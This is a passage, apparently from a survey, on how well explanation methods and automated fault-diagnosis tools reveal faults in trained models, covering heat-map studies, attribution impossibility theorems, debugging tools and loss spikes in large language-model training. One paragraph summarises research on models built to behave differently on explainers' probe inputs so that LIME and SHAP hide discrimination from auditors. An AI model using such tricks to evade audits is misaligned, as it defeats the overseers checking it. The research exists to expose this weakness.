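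A program that relies on the background can still name the right breed, so here the testers needed the heat maps to spot the problem. Most noticed that the highlighted area was not what they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the program. Adebayo and colleagues call this result disappointing, which seems slightly harsh, since the median rating fell from 4 to 2 for two of the three methods. The study did not compare heat maps with predictions alone, so it can't show how much of the fall the heat maps caused. The testers could also check the breeds themselves, which few people could do with a diagnosis from an X-ray.

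### When nobody mentions the shortcut

A forest that fills the whole picture is hard to overlook, but a subtler shortcut might leave a heat map that looks reasonable. Preece, Harborne and colleagues had already warned in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) that such a map can confirm what viewers already believe unless they also see contrasting cases.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this separately for shortcuts that the user suspects and ones that the user doesn't. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and gave one class in each collection a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slightly blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction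 switched to that class. They called a network spurious if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal. Because this test intervenes on the images, the team knew which networks were faulty without relying on any explanation.

They then compared heat maps in three situations. These are the similarity scores for the tag on hand X-rays:

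| Comparison | Gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a tagged image, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty against normal network, both on a tagged image | 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Faulty against normal network, both on an untagged image | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that someone who suspects the tag can confirm the suspicion by picking an image that has one. The second row measures false alarms. The normal network's heat maps looked moderately like the faulty network's because they also partly highlighted the tag, which the normal network didn't use. Guided backpropagation detected the tag best and also had the highest similarity in the false-alarm comparison, probably because it highlights the edges of printed letters whether or not the network uses them.

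The third row represents someone who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give this person no sign of the fault. Their own guide to the scores makes this less clear. They describe anything from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the two networks' heat maps did differ. But a developer normally has no healthy copy of the network to compare with, and even with one, a difference in how the networks treat untagged hands would not point to tags.

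The third row is also harder than many real cases, because real shortcuts are often common in the data. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the source tag, so a random sample of 20 horse heat maps had about a 99% chance of including at least one tagged image. Looking at many heat maps, or grouping them, is a reasonable way to find a frequent, visible shortcut. It helps much less with the blurred background, which all the attribution methods struggled to reveal even when the researchers knew where to look.

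Next, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The team warned some participants about possible shortcuts and told the rest nothing. Some saw SmoothGrad heat maps, some saw the most influential training images, and some saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, matters to a class. A control group saw only predictions. The median ratings were:

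| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model, although heat maps and TCAV lowered its rating by a point, to the middle of the scale. After a warning, only the people with TCAV rejected it. This fits how TCAV works, since someone has to name a concept before the method can test it. TCAV is therefore good for checking a suspicion, but it can't find a concept that nobody thought of.

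### Seeing the whole model and missing the mistake

These studies used networks that nobody can read directly, so their results might be due to explanations that left something out. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) removed that possibility by showing some participants the entire model. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that added up weighted features. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions.

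The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of how many bathrooms a flat of that size would normally have. It therefore priced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Someone who could see the weights had enough information to work out why.

People who saw the two-feature model's weights were better at guessing what it would predict. But on the flat with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. A second experiment with prices typical of the whole United States gave the same result. For a less strange flat, with two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price.

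In the third experiment, people gave their own estimate of every flat before they knew about the model, and the harmful effect disappeared. The team suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the flat itself. They tested this in a fourth experiment by showing some participants a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who got the message corrected the price more, and showing them the weights no longer did significant harm, though it did harm again when there was no message.

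These participants were members of the public who had come to price flats, and nobody had asked them to look for faults. The researchers, by contrast, found the troublesome flats by reading the model's weights and noticing how much an extra bathroom raised the predicted price. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The same information helped people who were looking for failures but hindered those who were just trying to use the predictions. An alert that an input is unusual may be more useful to people using the predictions than an explanation of the model.

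Professionals can also misread explanations. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two tools to look for common problems in data and models, then surveyed 197. The tools were SHAP, which explains models after training, and InterpretML's version of the readable additive models that Caruana's team used for pneumonia. The data scientists trusted both tools too much and often misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Kaur and other colleagues (2024) cite several later studies with similar results for practitioners and ordinary users.

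### One score, two opposite models

Better training might cure some of this misuse, but it would not help if the scores lacked the information that people want from them. SHAP borrows a formula from game theory. It replaces typical feature values with the real ones in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when each feature's turn comes. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline:

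sum of all scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

This looks like a guarantee of honesty, but a simple example shows its limits. Suppose two lenders' models each score applicants by income alone, and the baseline is an income of 0:

model A: f(x) = x/2

model B: f(x) = x up to 7.5, and 15 − x above that

For an applicant with an income of 10, models A and B both give 5, and both give 0 at the baseline. Any complete method therefore gives income a score of 5 in both cases. But earning a little more would raise the applicant's result from model A and lower it from model B, so the applicant can't use the attribution to decide what to do, even though it is correct for both models.

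Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. It rests on two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about.
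2. The possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways the user wants to tell apart near the input and are made of simple straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose the user must decide from the score whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. Call the chance of being right about the worst-case rising model the specificity, and the chance of being right about the worst-case falling model the sensitivity. The theorem says that

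specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no method of interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than a coin toss. The same limit applies to deciding whether a model responds to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

A worst case may not be typical, and trained networks may be smoother than model B. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a very simple family of curves, the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and a half of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all the tests. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, because they measure how the model behaves near the input, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

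The image result matters less than the others because each feature was a single pixel. Few people want to know what one pixel does, and a source tag covers hundreds of pixels. The results for tables are more worrying because lenders and hospitals use SHAP on that kind of data.

### Baselines and repeated questions

Another defence is to choose the baseline more carefully. In the experiments, integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum. But both were often close to guessing, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out that users can't know in advance which baseline suits their question.

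Integrated gradients can sometimes answer a contrastive question correctly. If the input is a photograph of a horse with a source tag and the baseline is the same photograph without the tag, all the scores fall on the tag and add up to exactly the difference it makes to the output. But this does the same job as editing the photograph and running the model twice, and somebody must already have thought of the tag.

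Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model many times with the feature changed and observing the output. If there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, they can calculate how many trials are enough. Suppose a 5% change in one feature could shift the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five random trials would find such a shift with a probability of at least 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about 20,000 for ten pixels of a watermark. That is feasible for a suspected watermark, but not for every possible group of pixels in a photograph.

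LIME and SHAP have a further weakness, because they run the model on altered inputs that often look unlike any real case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that behaved one way on real data and another way on such inputs. A model could discriminate against real people while its explanations pointed to something harmless. This matters most when a company has a motive to hide something from an auditor. Accidental bugs aren't designed to deceive, and Adebayo and colleagues deliberately limited their 2020 tests to these. But accidental bugs can also affect real and unrealistic inputs differently, so a reassuring explanation is weak evidence in either case.

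### Were the tests unfair to attribution?

Some of the bad results came from flaws in the tests. A common test deletes the features that a method ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, tried this on a network that looks for security flaws in computer code. Deleting the fifth of the words ranked highest by either the gradient or integrated gradients lowered the network's confidence from 100% to about 28%, but deleting a random fifth lowered it to 12%. The test therefore rates a random choice as the best explanation, which is absurd. A likely reason is that code with words missing looks like nothing the network saw in training, so its confidence may collapse whichever words are deleted.

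Their alternative avoids damaged inputs. One version works like this:

1. Take a trained network and continue training it on examples with a small added pattern, so that it gradually learns to give a chosen answer whenever the pattern is present.
2. Save a copy of the network every few rounds.
3. Show each copy an input with the pattern and record how confident it is in the chosen answer.
4. Work out how much of the pattern the explanation method ranks among the most important features for each copy.
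5. Calculate the correlation between the two series of numbers.

If the method is faithful, the pattern should become more prominent in the explanation as the network relies on it more. In one example, the correlation was 0.979 for the gradient and 0.607 for LIME. All ten methods appeared to fail on complex data in the older tests, but some, including integrated gradients, worked well in the new ones. He and colleagues also found that choosing a method this way helped developers detect spurious correlations.

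This is good evidence that the older tests underrated some methods. But a correlation measures only whether two series move together. A method whose coverage of the pattern rose from 1% to 5% in step with the network's confidence could get a perfect score, even though a person would still not notice the pattern. The inputs also always contained the pattern, so the test resembles the case in which Adebayo and colleagues had already found attribution useful in 2022.

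The good result for integrated gradients is compatible with the impossibility theorem. The result concerns finding the region of an image that led to an answer, while the theorem concerns predicting how the answer will change if someone alters one feature slightly. Someone investigating a failure often needs to do both.

### Rudin's case for models that need no explanation

Cynthia Rudin took a more radical position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), arguing that any explanation simpler than a black box must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would be the same as the black box, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are. Her argument is especially strong for unexpected behaviour because, as the earlier arithmetic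 showed, high overall fidelity may hide every failure.

Rudin also found that readable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of past offences. She therefore rejected the usual argument for black boxes, that they are more accurate. Her best-known example is a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences. It predicted whether people would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in American courts that can use more than 130 factors. One reason to expect this is that a dataset often allows many different models with almost the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple.

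The experiments with flats are the most direct challenge to Rudin's view. The model was as readable as a model can be, and ordinary users still followed it when it made an obvious mistake. Kaur and colleagues likewise found that data scientists over-trusted a tool built on readable models. Both results are compatible with Rudin's main claim, that a readable model's explanation is true, but they show that a true explanation isn't enough if the person is looking at the wrong thing.

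Accuracy is a stronger objection, but only for some tasks. Nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises a horse or translates a contract as well as a large neural network. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that justify a decision by matching parts of the image to similar parts of training images, though a person still has to judge what the matched parts have in common. Her argument seems right when the inputs are a few dozen meaningful measurements, as with loans or the risk of dying from pneumonia, and anyone who prefers a black box for these tasks should have to justify it. The argument is little help to someone who already has a misbehaving language model.

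### Rankings that change with the random seed

The abundance of equally good models also limits attribution. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can at once be faithful to each model, remain stable when someone retrains the model, and order every pair of features. They checked the proof by computer.

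Suppose a lender's data include income and the ratio of debt to income, which tend to move together. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another run, with a different random seed, produces an equally accurate model that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking of the two features has to put income first for one model and second for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete ranking can't contain ties. So a ranking can't be faithful, stable and complete at once.

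"Complete" means something different here than in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, where it concerns what the scores add up to. Caraker and colleagues describe that earlier theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is wrong because SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two features are interchangeable, their order can flip in half of all retraining runs. If a lender tells a rejected applicant that income was the main reason, that answer may depend only on the random seed used in training. They recommend training at least 25 models and averaging the scores, which reduces flips to below 1% and shows interchangeable features as tied.

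Averaging suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter in the data, but it is much less useful for investigating a failure. Somebody who asks why a particular model turned down an applicant wants to know about that model, and an average over 25 others may not describe any of them. For that question it is better to give up stability. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP still calculates its scores correctly for the individual model. A fault in that model is real even though a retrained model would have a different one.

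By 2026, the criticisms had narrowed what a user can expect from attribution but had not made it useless. It can help confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, preferably with a follow-up edit to the input. The evidence that it alerts people to shortcuts they had not thought of is much weaker, even with the more encouraging results from newer tests. None of these experiments gives a true miss rate, because they measured how similar heat maps were and how people rated a model, not how many faults a determined team would find in a free search. Auditing games for language models, in which some researchers hide a fault and others try to find it, come closer to that.

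## Automatic diagnosis of faulty training programs, 2020 to 2026

CNNVis and DGMTracker helped experts trace a stuck training run to its cause, but only if the experts knew what to look at next. From about 2020, software engineers built tools that automatically search training runs for known types of fault. They tested most of these tools on programs whose faults were already known, so the results show how often a diagnosis missed the fault, which the heat-map studies could not show.

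### Bugs that cause no error message

*Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2022) cites earlier studies which found that crashes account for only a fraction of the bugs in training programs. Most are logic errors or unsuitable settings that let the program finish but produce a worse model than it should.

A model's outputs don't reveal whether its training program has a bug. Every model makes some mistakes, so a wrong prediction doesn't mean that the program is faulty. Disappointing accuracy doesn't either, because nobody knows in advance how accurate a model from a bug-free program would be on a new problem. A developer who gets 80% accuracy can't tell whether that is the best the data allow or whether a bug has lowered it by 15 points. Training is also partly random, so a small drop between two runs may be due to chance.

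### From recorded numbers to a named fault

Most of the tools work like this:

1. The developer adds a callback, a short piece of code that runs at intervals during training.
2. The callback records the loss, the accuracy, and the weights, outputs and gradients of each layer.
3. The tool compares these numbers with fixed rules, or passes them to a classifier that has learned from faulty runs.
4. It reports a symptom or a fault, and often suggests a change.

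Wardat, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *DeepDiagnosis*, describe a tool with rules for eight symptoms and list the likely causes of each. Four of them show the pattern:

| Symptom | Rule | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing gradient | The average size of a layer's gradients falls below 0.0000001 | Too many layers, low learning rate, sigmoid or similar units, bad starting weights |
| Dead units | More than 70% of a layer's ReLUs output 0 | Learning rate too high or too low, large negative bias (a constant added to each sum), bad starting weights |
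| Loss not decreasing, or oscillating | The loss is no lower than its average over the previous five steps | Bad data, too many or too few layers, learning rate too high or too low, wrong activation function |
| Unchanged weights | The weights match their average over the previous five steps | Very low learning rate, wrong loss or final activation function, bad starting weights |

Other tools also check for slow convergence, where accuracy rises too slowly. A rule for this is hard to set because a healthy run on a difficult problem can be slow too.

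The learning rate is a possible cause of all eight symptoms in DeepDiagnosis, and bad starting weights are a possible cause of six, so detecting a symptom does little to narrow down the cause. One bug can also produce several symptoms. If too high a learning rate leaves most of the ReLUs stuck at zero, many weights stop changing and the loss goes flat. DeepDiagnosis stops the run at the first symptom it detects, so its report can depend on which threshold the run crosses first.

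The tool chooses among the causes using a decision tree with 24 rules. It considers the symptom, the layer, and whether the problem arose in the forward or backward pass. Then it checks the data, the starting weights and the learning rate, beginning with the most common cause. This order is sensible, but some of the checks are crude. To check the learning rate, the tool divides the size of the gradients by the size of the weights and compares the result with a target of about 0.001. A lower result means the learning rate may be too low, and a higher one means it is probably too high, so applying the rule literally would flag almost every run.

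### One program from symptom to root cause

A developer posted a small network on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It was supposed to sort examples into two classes but gave bad results, and the developer suspected the data. The last layer had a single unit, followed by softmax, an activation function that turns a layer's sums into probabilities:

output of unit i = e^sᵢ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ)

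With only one unit, softmax computes e^s / e^s, where s is the unit's sum, and the result is always 1. The network therefore gave the same answer for every input. A constant output has a slope of 0, so no error signal reached the layers below and they could not learn. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid fixes this, because a sigmoid gives different outputs for different sums.

Wardat and colleagues tried four tools on this program. AutoTrainer, which Xiaoyu Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, detected dying ReLUs. It tried a different activation function, batch normalisation and new starting weights, but accuracy stayed at 50% and it stopped without fixing the program. AutoTrainer correctly detected a problem but explained it poorly. Tools of this kind typically count ReLUs as dying when their gradients stay at 0 while accuracy is low, and here the softmax above them would have been enough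 to cause that.

UMLAUT, a tool for advising developers, reported nothing. DeepLocalize reported a symptom, a numerical error in the weight updates of layer 7. DeepDiagnosis reported the same error and recommended changing its root cause, the activation function in layer 8.

DeepDiagnosis did not repeat that success in a later study. In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran it 20 times on a program from the same post. It recommended changing the learning rate, which could not fix the program because its output is constant at any learning rate.

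### What the answers explain

AutoTrainer looks for five symptoms: vanishing gradients, exploding gradients, dying ReLUs, an oscillating loss and slow convergence. For each symptom it tries an ordered list of repairs until the symptom disappears. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) reports that it found 316 problems in 262 programs and fixed 309. This is useful to someone who just wants a working model, but a successful repair explains little about the fault, because a repair such as batch normalisation can cure several different faults, as the CNNVis case showed. AutoTrainer also applies each repair to the partly trained model instead of restarting training, so a success doesn't show that the repair would have prevented the failure.

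*DeepFD* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2022) learns the link between symptoms and faults instead of relying on fixed rules. The researchers planted faults in 233 working programs to produce 4,460 altered versions. They recorded 20 quantities as each version trained, such as the number of times the loss rose, and summarised each quantity in eight ways, such as its average and variance. Three classifiers learned from these 160 numbers to recognise five types of fault: a wrong loss function, optimiser (the method for updating the weights), activation function, learning rate or number of epochs (passes through the training data). DeepFD reports every fault that any of the three classifiers detects, along with the relevant lines of code.

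In one example, a network's accuracy had stuck at about 50% on XOR, the task of telling whether two binary inputs differ. The program had an unsuitable learning rate and loss function and too few epochs. DeepFD found all three faults, but it also flagged the activation functions, so it reported four of the five kinds of fault it can recognise. It doesn't report whether a learning rate is too high or too low, or which layer has the wrong activation function.

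Before, during and after training, Ben Braiek and Khomh's tool, TheDeepChecker, checks for properties that any sound training program should have. Checking the starting weights before training makes a fault easier to explain, because it has not yet caused several symptoms. Morovati and colleagues report that TheDeepChecker identified bugs with 75% accuracy, compared with 60% for Amazon's SageMaker Debugger.

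UMLAUT is designed with more attention to the person reading its messages. It applies ten rules of thumb, sorts its messages by severity and adds advice with sample code. In a study with 15 people and six planted bugs, developers found it useful. Two industry engineers tried TheDeepChecker. These studies are too small to show how often a message leads an ordinary developer to the right cause.

Cockpit, which Frank Schneider, Felix Dangel and Philipp Hennig presented in 2021, displays live measurements of training and leaves the diagnosis to the user. One of its instruments estimates where each step lands in the local valley of the loss. It reads −1 if the step has zero length, 0 if it lands at the bottom and 1 if it lands equally high on the other side. For the loss θ²/2 from the first section, the reading would be η − 1. The learning rate of 2.5 that made training diverge would therefore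 give 1.5, a sign that the steps are too long.

### Explaining the detector instead of the failure

*Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Jahan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) introduces DEFault, which classifies faults in stages. One classifier predicts whether a program is faulty, seven more detect broad categories of fault, and others narrow down problems with settings such as the learning rate. For faults in the layers, DEFault calculates SHAP scores for features of the code, such as the number of layers of each type.

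SHAP scores can work well for diagnosing faulty training programs. One program that sorted photographs of car crashes into three levels of severity was about 32% accurate, roughly the same as guessing. The SHAP scores pointed to the number of softmax functions, which was zero, and the program did need one. But Jahan and colleagues had only seven real layer faults to test this part of the tool on. The tool ranked the correct feature first for four of them and in the top five for six.

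Even a correct SHAP score explains only why the classifier called a program faulty, which may not be why training failed. For example, graphics memory use was among the most influential features in detecting faults. It may be a good clue, but a developer would not usually repair a network by changing it.

In a case study, a program for the image generator PixelCNN had the wrong loss function, too few epochs, and layers that were too small and too few. DEFault found all of these fault categories, but it and DeepFD both reported an optimiser fault that did not exist. The wrong loss function had left loss and accuracy almost flat, as a bad optimiser might. The SHAP scores correctly pointed to the number of layers and units, but did not show that the network needed more of them.

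### High detection rates on programs that are all faulty

Jahan and colleagues compared five tools on 52 faulty programs from the collection Cao's team assembled. They counted a diagnosis as correct if it named at least one of a program's faults.

| Tool | Detected that the program was faulty | Named a correct fault category |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTrainer | 23% | 19% |
| DeepLocalize | 69% | 13% |
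| UMLAUT | 91% | 27% |
| DeepFD | 90% | 52% |
| DEFault | 94% | 63% |

The first column is much less impressive than it looks, because every program in the test was faulty, so a tool that always raised an alarm would score 100%. UMLAUT almost always raises one. Humbatova and colleagues found that it reported a missing softmax layer for every program they analysed, including those that already had one. *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults* (2023) reports another test, in which UMLAUT flagged 43 of 44 faulty models but diagnosed only 13 correctly.

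Diagnosis tools also report problems in working models. UMLAUT warned of possible overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely) in 68 of 78 working models for handwritten digits. DeepDiagnosis reported dead units in 35 of those models and in 21 of 35 working models for small photographs. Some of these reports may be accurate, since DeepTracker found dead filters in a training run that had gone well, but they would still send a developer looking for a harmless fault.

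DEFault recognised 95% of the correct programs in its own test set. But its developers made all their programs by altering 60 originals, so versions of the same original probably appeared in both the training and test sets. Its accuracy at naming the category of fault fell from 92% on that test set to 63% on the 52 programs from other sources.

### What happened in independent tests

Humbatova's team compared four tools, none of which they had built: DeepFD, DeepDiagnosis, UMLAUT and Neuralint, which checks code against 23 rules without running it. They started with the 58 real faulty programs in Cao's collection, but an earlier check had found only nine of them reliably reproducible. In the others, the code didn't match the original post, the fault didn't appear, or the supposed fix didn't help. These problems cast doubt on the table above, which relies on the same collection.

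Published diagnoses of the same program also conflict. For the car-crash program, Jahan's team followed the accepted answer on Stack Overflow and blamed the loss function, the activation function and the number of output units. Cao's team had accepted DeepFD's diagnosis, which was a bad learning rate and too few epochs.

The independent test added 13 programs with one planted fault each to the nine real ones. It measured recall, the share of a program's known faults that a tool named, and precision, the share of the named faults that were correct. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) later gave the same programs to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI.

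| Tool | Recall, one known fix | Precision, one known fix | Recall, alternative fixes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

DeepFD had the best recall of the older tools, but this may be partly because it lists many possible fault types. Nine of the planted faults belonged to the five types it can report. For those nine programs, its lists contained three types on average and included the right one four times. Random lists of the same lengths would have included it between five and six times on average. Nine programs are far too few to show that DeepFD does no better than chance, but these results give little reason to trust it.

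The last column allows for failures that can be fixed in more than one way. The researchers changed one setting at a time, trained each new version ten times, and kept the versions that did at least as well as the known fix. They found an average of 69 alternatives for each planted fault and 28 for each real one, which casts doubt on the idea that a failure has a single root cause. If a network stops training too early, a higher learning rate or more epochs might each have prevented the failure, so the low learning rate and the small number of epochs could each reasonably be called the cause.

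But counting the alternatives probably makes the tools look better than they are. The search accepted any change that did not make the model worse, so a successful version could include changes that did nothing. In the softmax program, DeepDiagnosis's recall rose from 0 to 0.5 once alternatives counted, although its advice about the learning rate could not have fixed the network by itself.

All of these tools also concentrate on the model and its training. A tool that records only losses and gradients could easily misdiagnose bad data as a bad setting. Morovati and colleagues built FL4Deep, which examines the data and the software environment as well. On 100 faulty scripts, it was more accurate than four earlier tools for three of six kinds of fault. It identified data problems with 84% accuracy and mismatches between the software libraries used in training and deployment with 100% accuracy.

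### Language models that read the code

GPT-4 did far better than the older tools, even though it did not observe a training run. Kim and colleagues gave it the code and a description of the task, usually with the dataset's name, and asked it to list possible faults. It found every planted fault and, on average, 62% of the real ones. Its precision was also higher than that of the other tools.

These results may overstate GPT-4's ability a little. The real programs came from old public posts with public answers, which GPT-4 may have seen in training. The planted faults were in standard examples, where an odd setting stands out. GPT-4 also gave 6.5 suggestions per program on average, some of them general advice. For one program with a wrong learning rate, its recall was only 0.10, and on one attempt it got into a loop and listed 191 possible faults. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the leading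 models of 2026 are much more capable, so these figures probably understate what language models can now do.

A list of suspected faults based on the code alone can't show which one damaged a particular run. To find out, someone has to change one setting and train again. AI agents that can run programs could do this themselves, testing each suspected fault in turn.

GPT-4 also did well at repair, with results 82% better than the next best tool. Random search often beat AutoTrainer. In preliminary trials, the researchers told GPT-4 which parts of the code were faulty, and its repairs hardly changed. It may have been replacing doubtful settings with ones that usually work, which requires no diagnosis. If a repair changes five settings and the network then trains well, the developer still doesn't know which setting caused the problem.

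## Explaining instability in large training runs, 2022 to 2026

Developers of large language models can rarely test a suspected bad setting by changing it and training again, as they could with a small network, because one run may keep a thousand processors busy for two months. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss normally falls smoothly, but sometimes it jumps within a few steps. Some of these loss spikes disappear on their own, while others ruin the model.

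### Going back and skipping the data

Google's PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, had roughly 20 spikes during training. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes, the developers responded to each spike by returning to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from about 100 steps earlier and skipping the batch of text that had triggered the spike.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss spikes in PaLM's training did not recur when its developers replayed the same batches from different checkpoints. The text in those batches was therefore not enough to cause a spike on its own. It may still have contributed, since a batch might do harm only when the parameters are already in a vulnerable state.

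Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues tested this in much smaller models, which they made unstable with high learning rates. When they skipped the batches that triggered spikes, new spikes appeared a few steps later. This resembles the run in which an expert removed a bright green image and the network later failed on a picture of a plane. In both cases particular examples triggered the failure, but the weakness was in the model or its training.

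*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that returning to a checkpoint stopped the loss spikes only temporarily. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, describes skipping the update when the loss spikes and putting its examples back into later batches at random. The team found that this worked well, although it should only have postponed the spikes if the examples were harmful by themselves.

Spikes can also occur later in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a detector that compares the loss at each step with its recent history. In an earlier model, K2-V2, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training, but in the team's new 32-billion-parameter model only 52% did.

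### The logbook of OPT-175B

Meta trained its language model OPT-175B between November 2021 and January 2022. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the full day-to-day logbook. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the model, the logbook is 114 pages long and the run was making progress for only an estimated 52% to 59% of the time.

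Hardware failures caused much of the delay in training OPT, but the loss also diverged repeatedly. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that divergence of the loss, growth in the final layer's outputs, and a crash of the loss scale to 0 tended to occur together. The loss scale is a multiplier that stops small gradients from rounding to zero in 16-bit arithmetic. The training program lowers it whenever the scaled gradients become too large to represent, so a crash suggests that they kept overflowing.

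The team used these signs to choose where to restart. They looked for a checkpoint with a healthy loss scale, after which the final layer's outputs would shrink, and continued from there with a lower learning rate. They also tried resetting the loss scale, which fixed some divergences but not others, and switching to a simpler optimiser, which made progress stall. Limiting gradient size more strictly helped early in training.

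This diagnostic knowledge was useful because it got the model trained. But it didn't show which of the three signs came first or what started the instability. Lowering the learning rate can also fix many faults, so its success is weak evidence of which one was present.

### When the steps are too long for the curve

A learning rate that works at the start of training can become too high later. The first section's example had the loss θ²/2, which has a curvature of 1. If the curvature is a, the loss is aθ²/2 and its slope is aθ, so one step of gradient descent gives

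new θ = θ − ηaθ = (1 − ηa) × θ

The error shrinks only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, where η is the learning rate and a is the curvature. Training therefore diverges once the curvature exceeds 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. A curvature of 15 multiplies the error by −0.5 at each step, so the parameter θ jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but settles. A curvature of 25 multiplies it by −1.5, and after ten steps the error is about 58 times as large.

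A network's loss has a different curvature in each direction of parameter space, and the largest curvature, called the sharpness, determines whether training is stable. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured the sharpness of small image classifiers during training and found that it kept rising until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the parameters then began to oscillate in the sharpest direction. The oscillations grew, and the loss spiked after about 215 steps.

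The loss then kept falling, though unevenly, and the sharpness stayed at or just above the limit, even though the run should have diverged completely according to the formula. In another run, the team lowered the learning rate, which raised the limit, and the sharpness began to climb again. They could not explain why it rises.

These findings make it harder to explain a spike by the sharpness crossing the limit, because such networks can spend much of their training there without a serious failure. The experiments also used every training example at each step. Large runs use small random batches, and the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value with those.

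*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) discusses a model with two parameters that shows how a run can spike and recover. Its loss is

L = (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2

The loss is zero along the curved valley where w₁w₂ = 1, and the curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂². Suppose training starts at w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 0.21 with a learning rate of 0.1. The curvature is about 25, above the limit of 20. The loss starts at about 0.001, climbs to about 8.4 by the twelfth step, and is close to zero again by the eighteenth. By then w₁ has fallen to about 3.6 and the curvature to about 13, so the run is stable. This example uses no data, so bad data can't have caused the spike.

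According to the same paper, it is still unknown whether spikes in large runs work this way. The other possible causes it lists are ordinary crossings of the stability limit and escapes from one region of the loss to another.

### Adam's delayed reaction

Most large runs use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each parameter to the size of its recent gradients. It keeps a running average, v, of the squared gradients. Leaving out some details, its rule is

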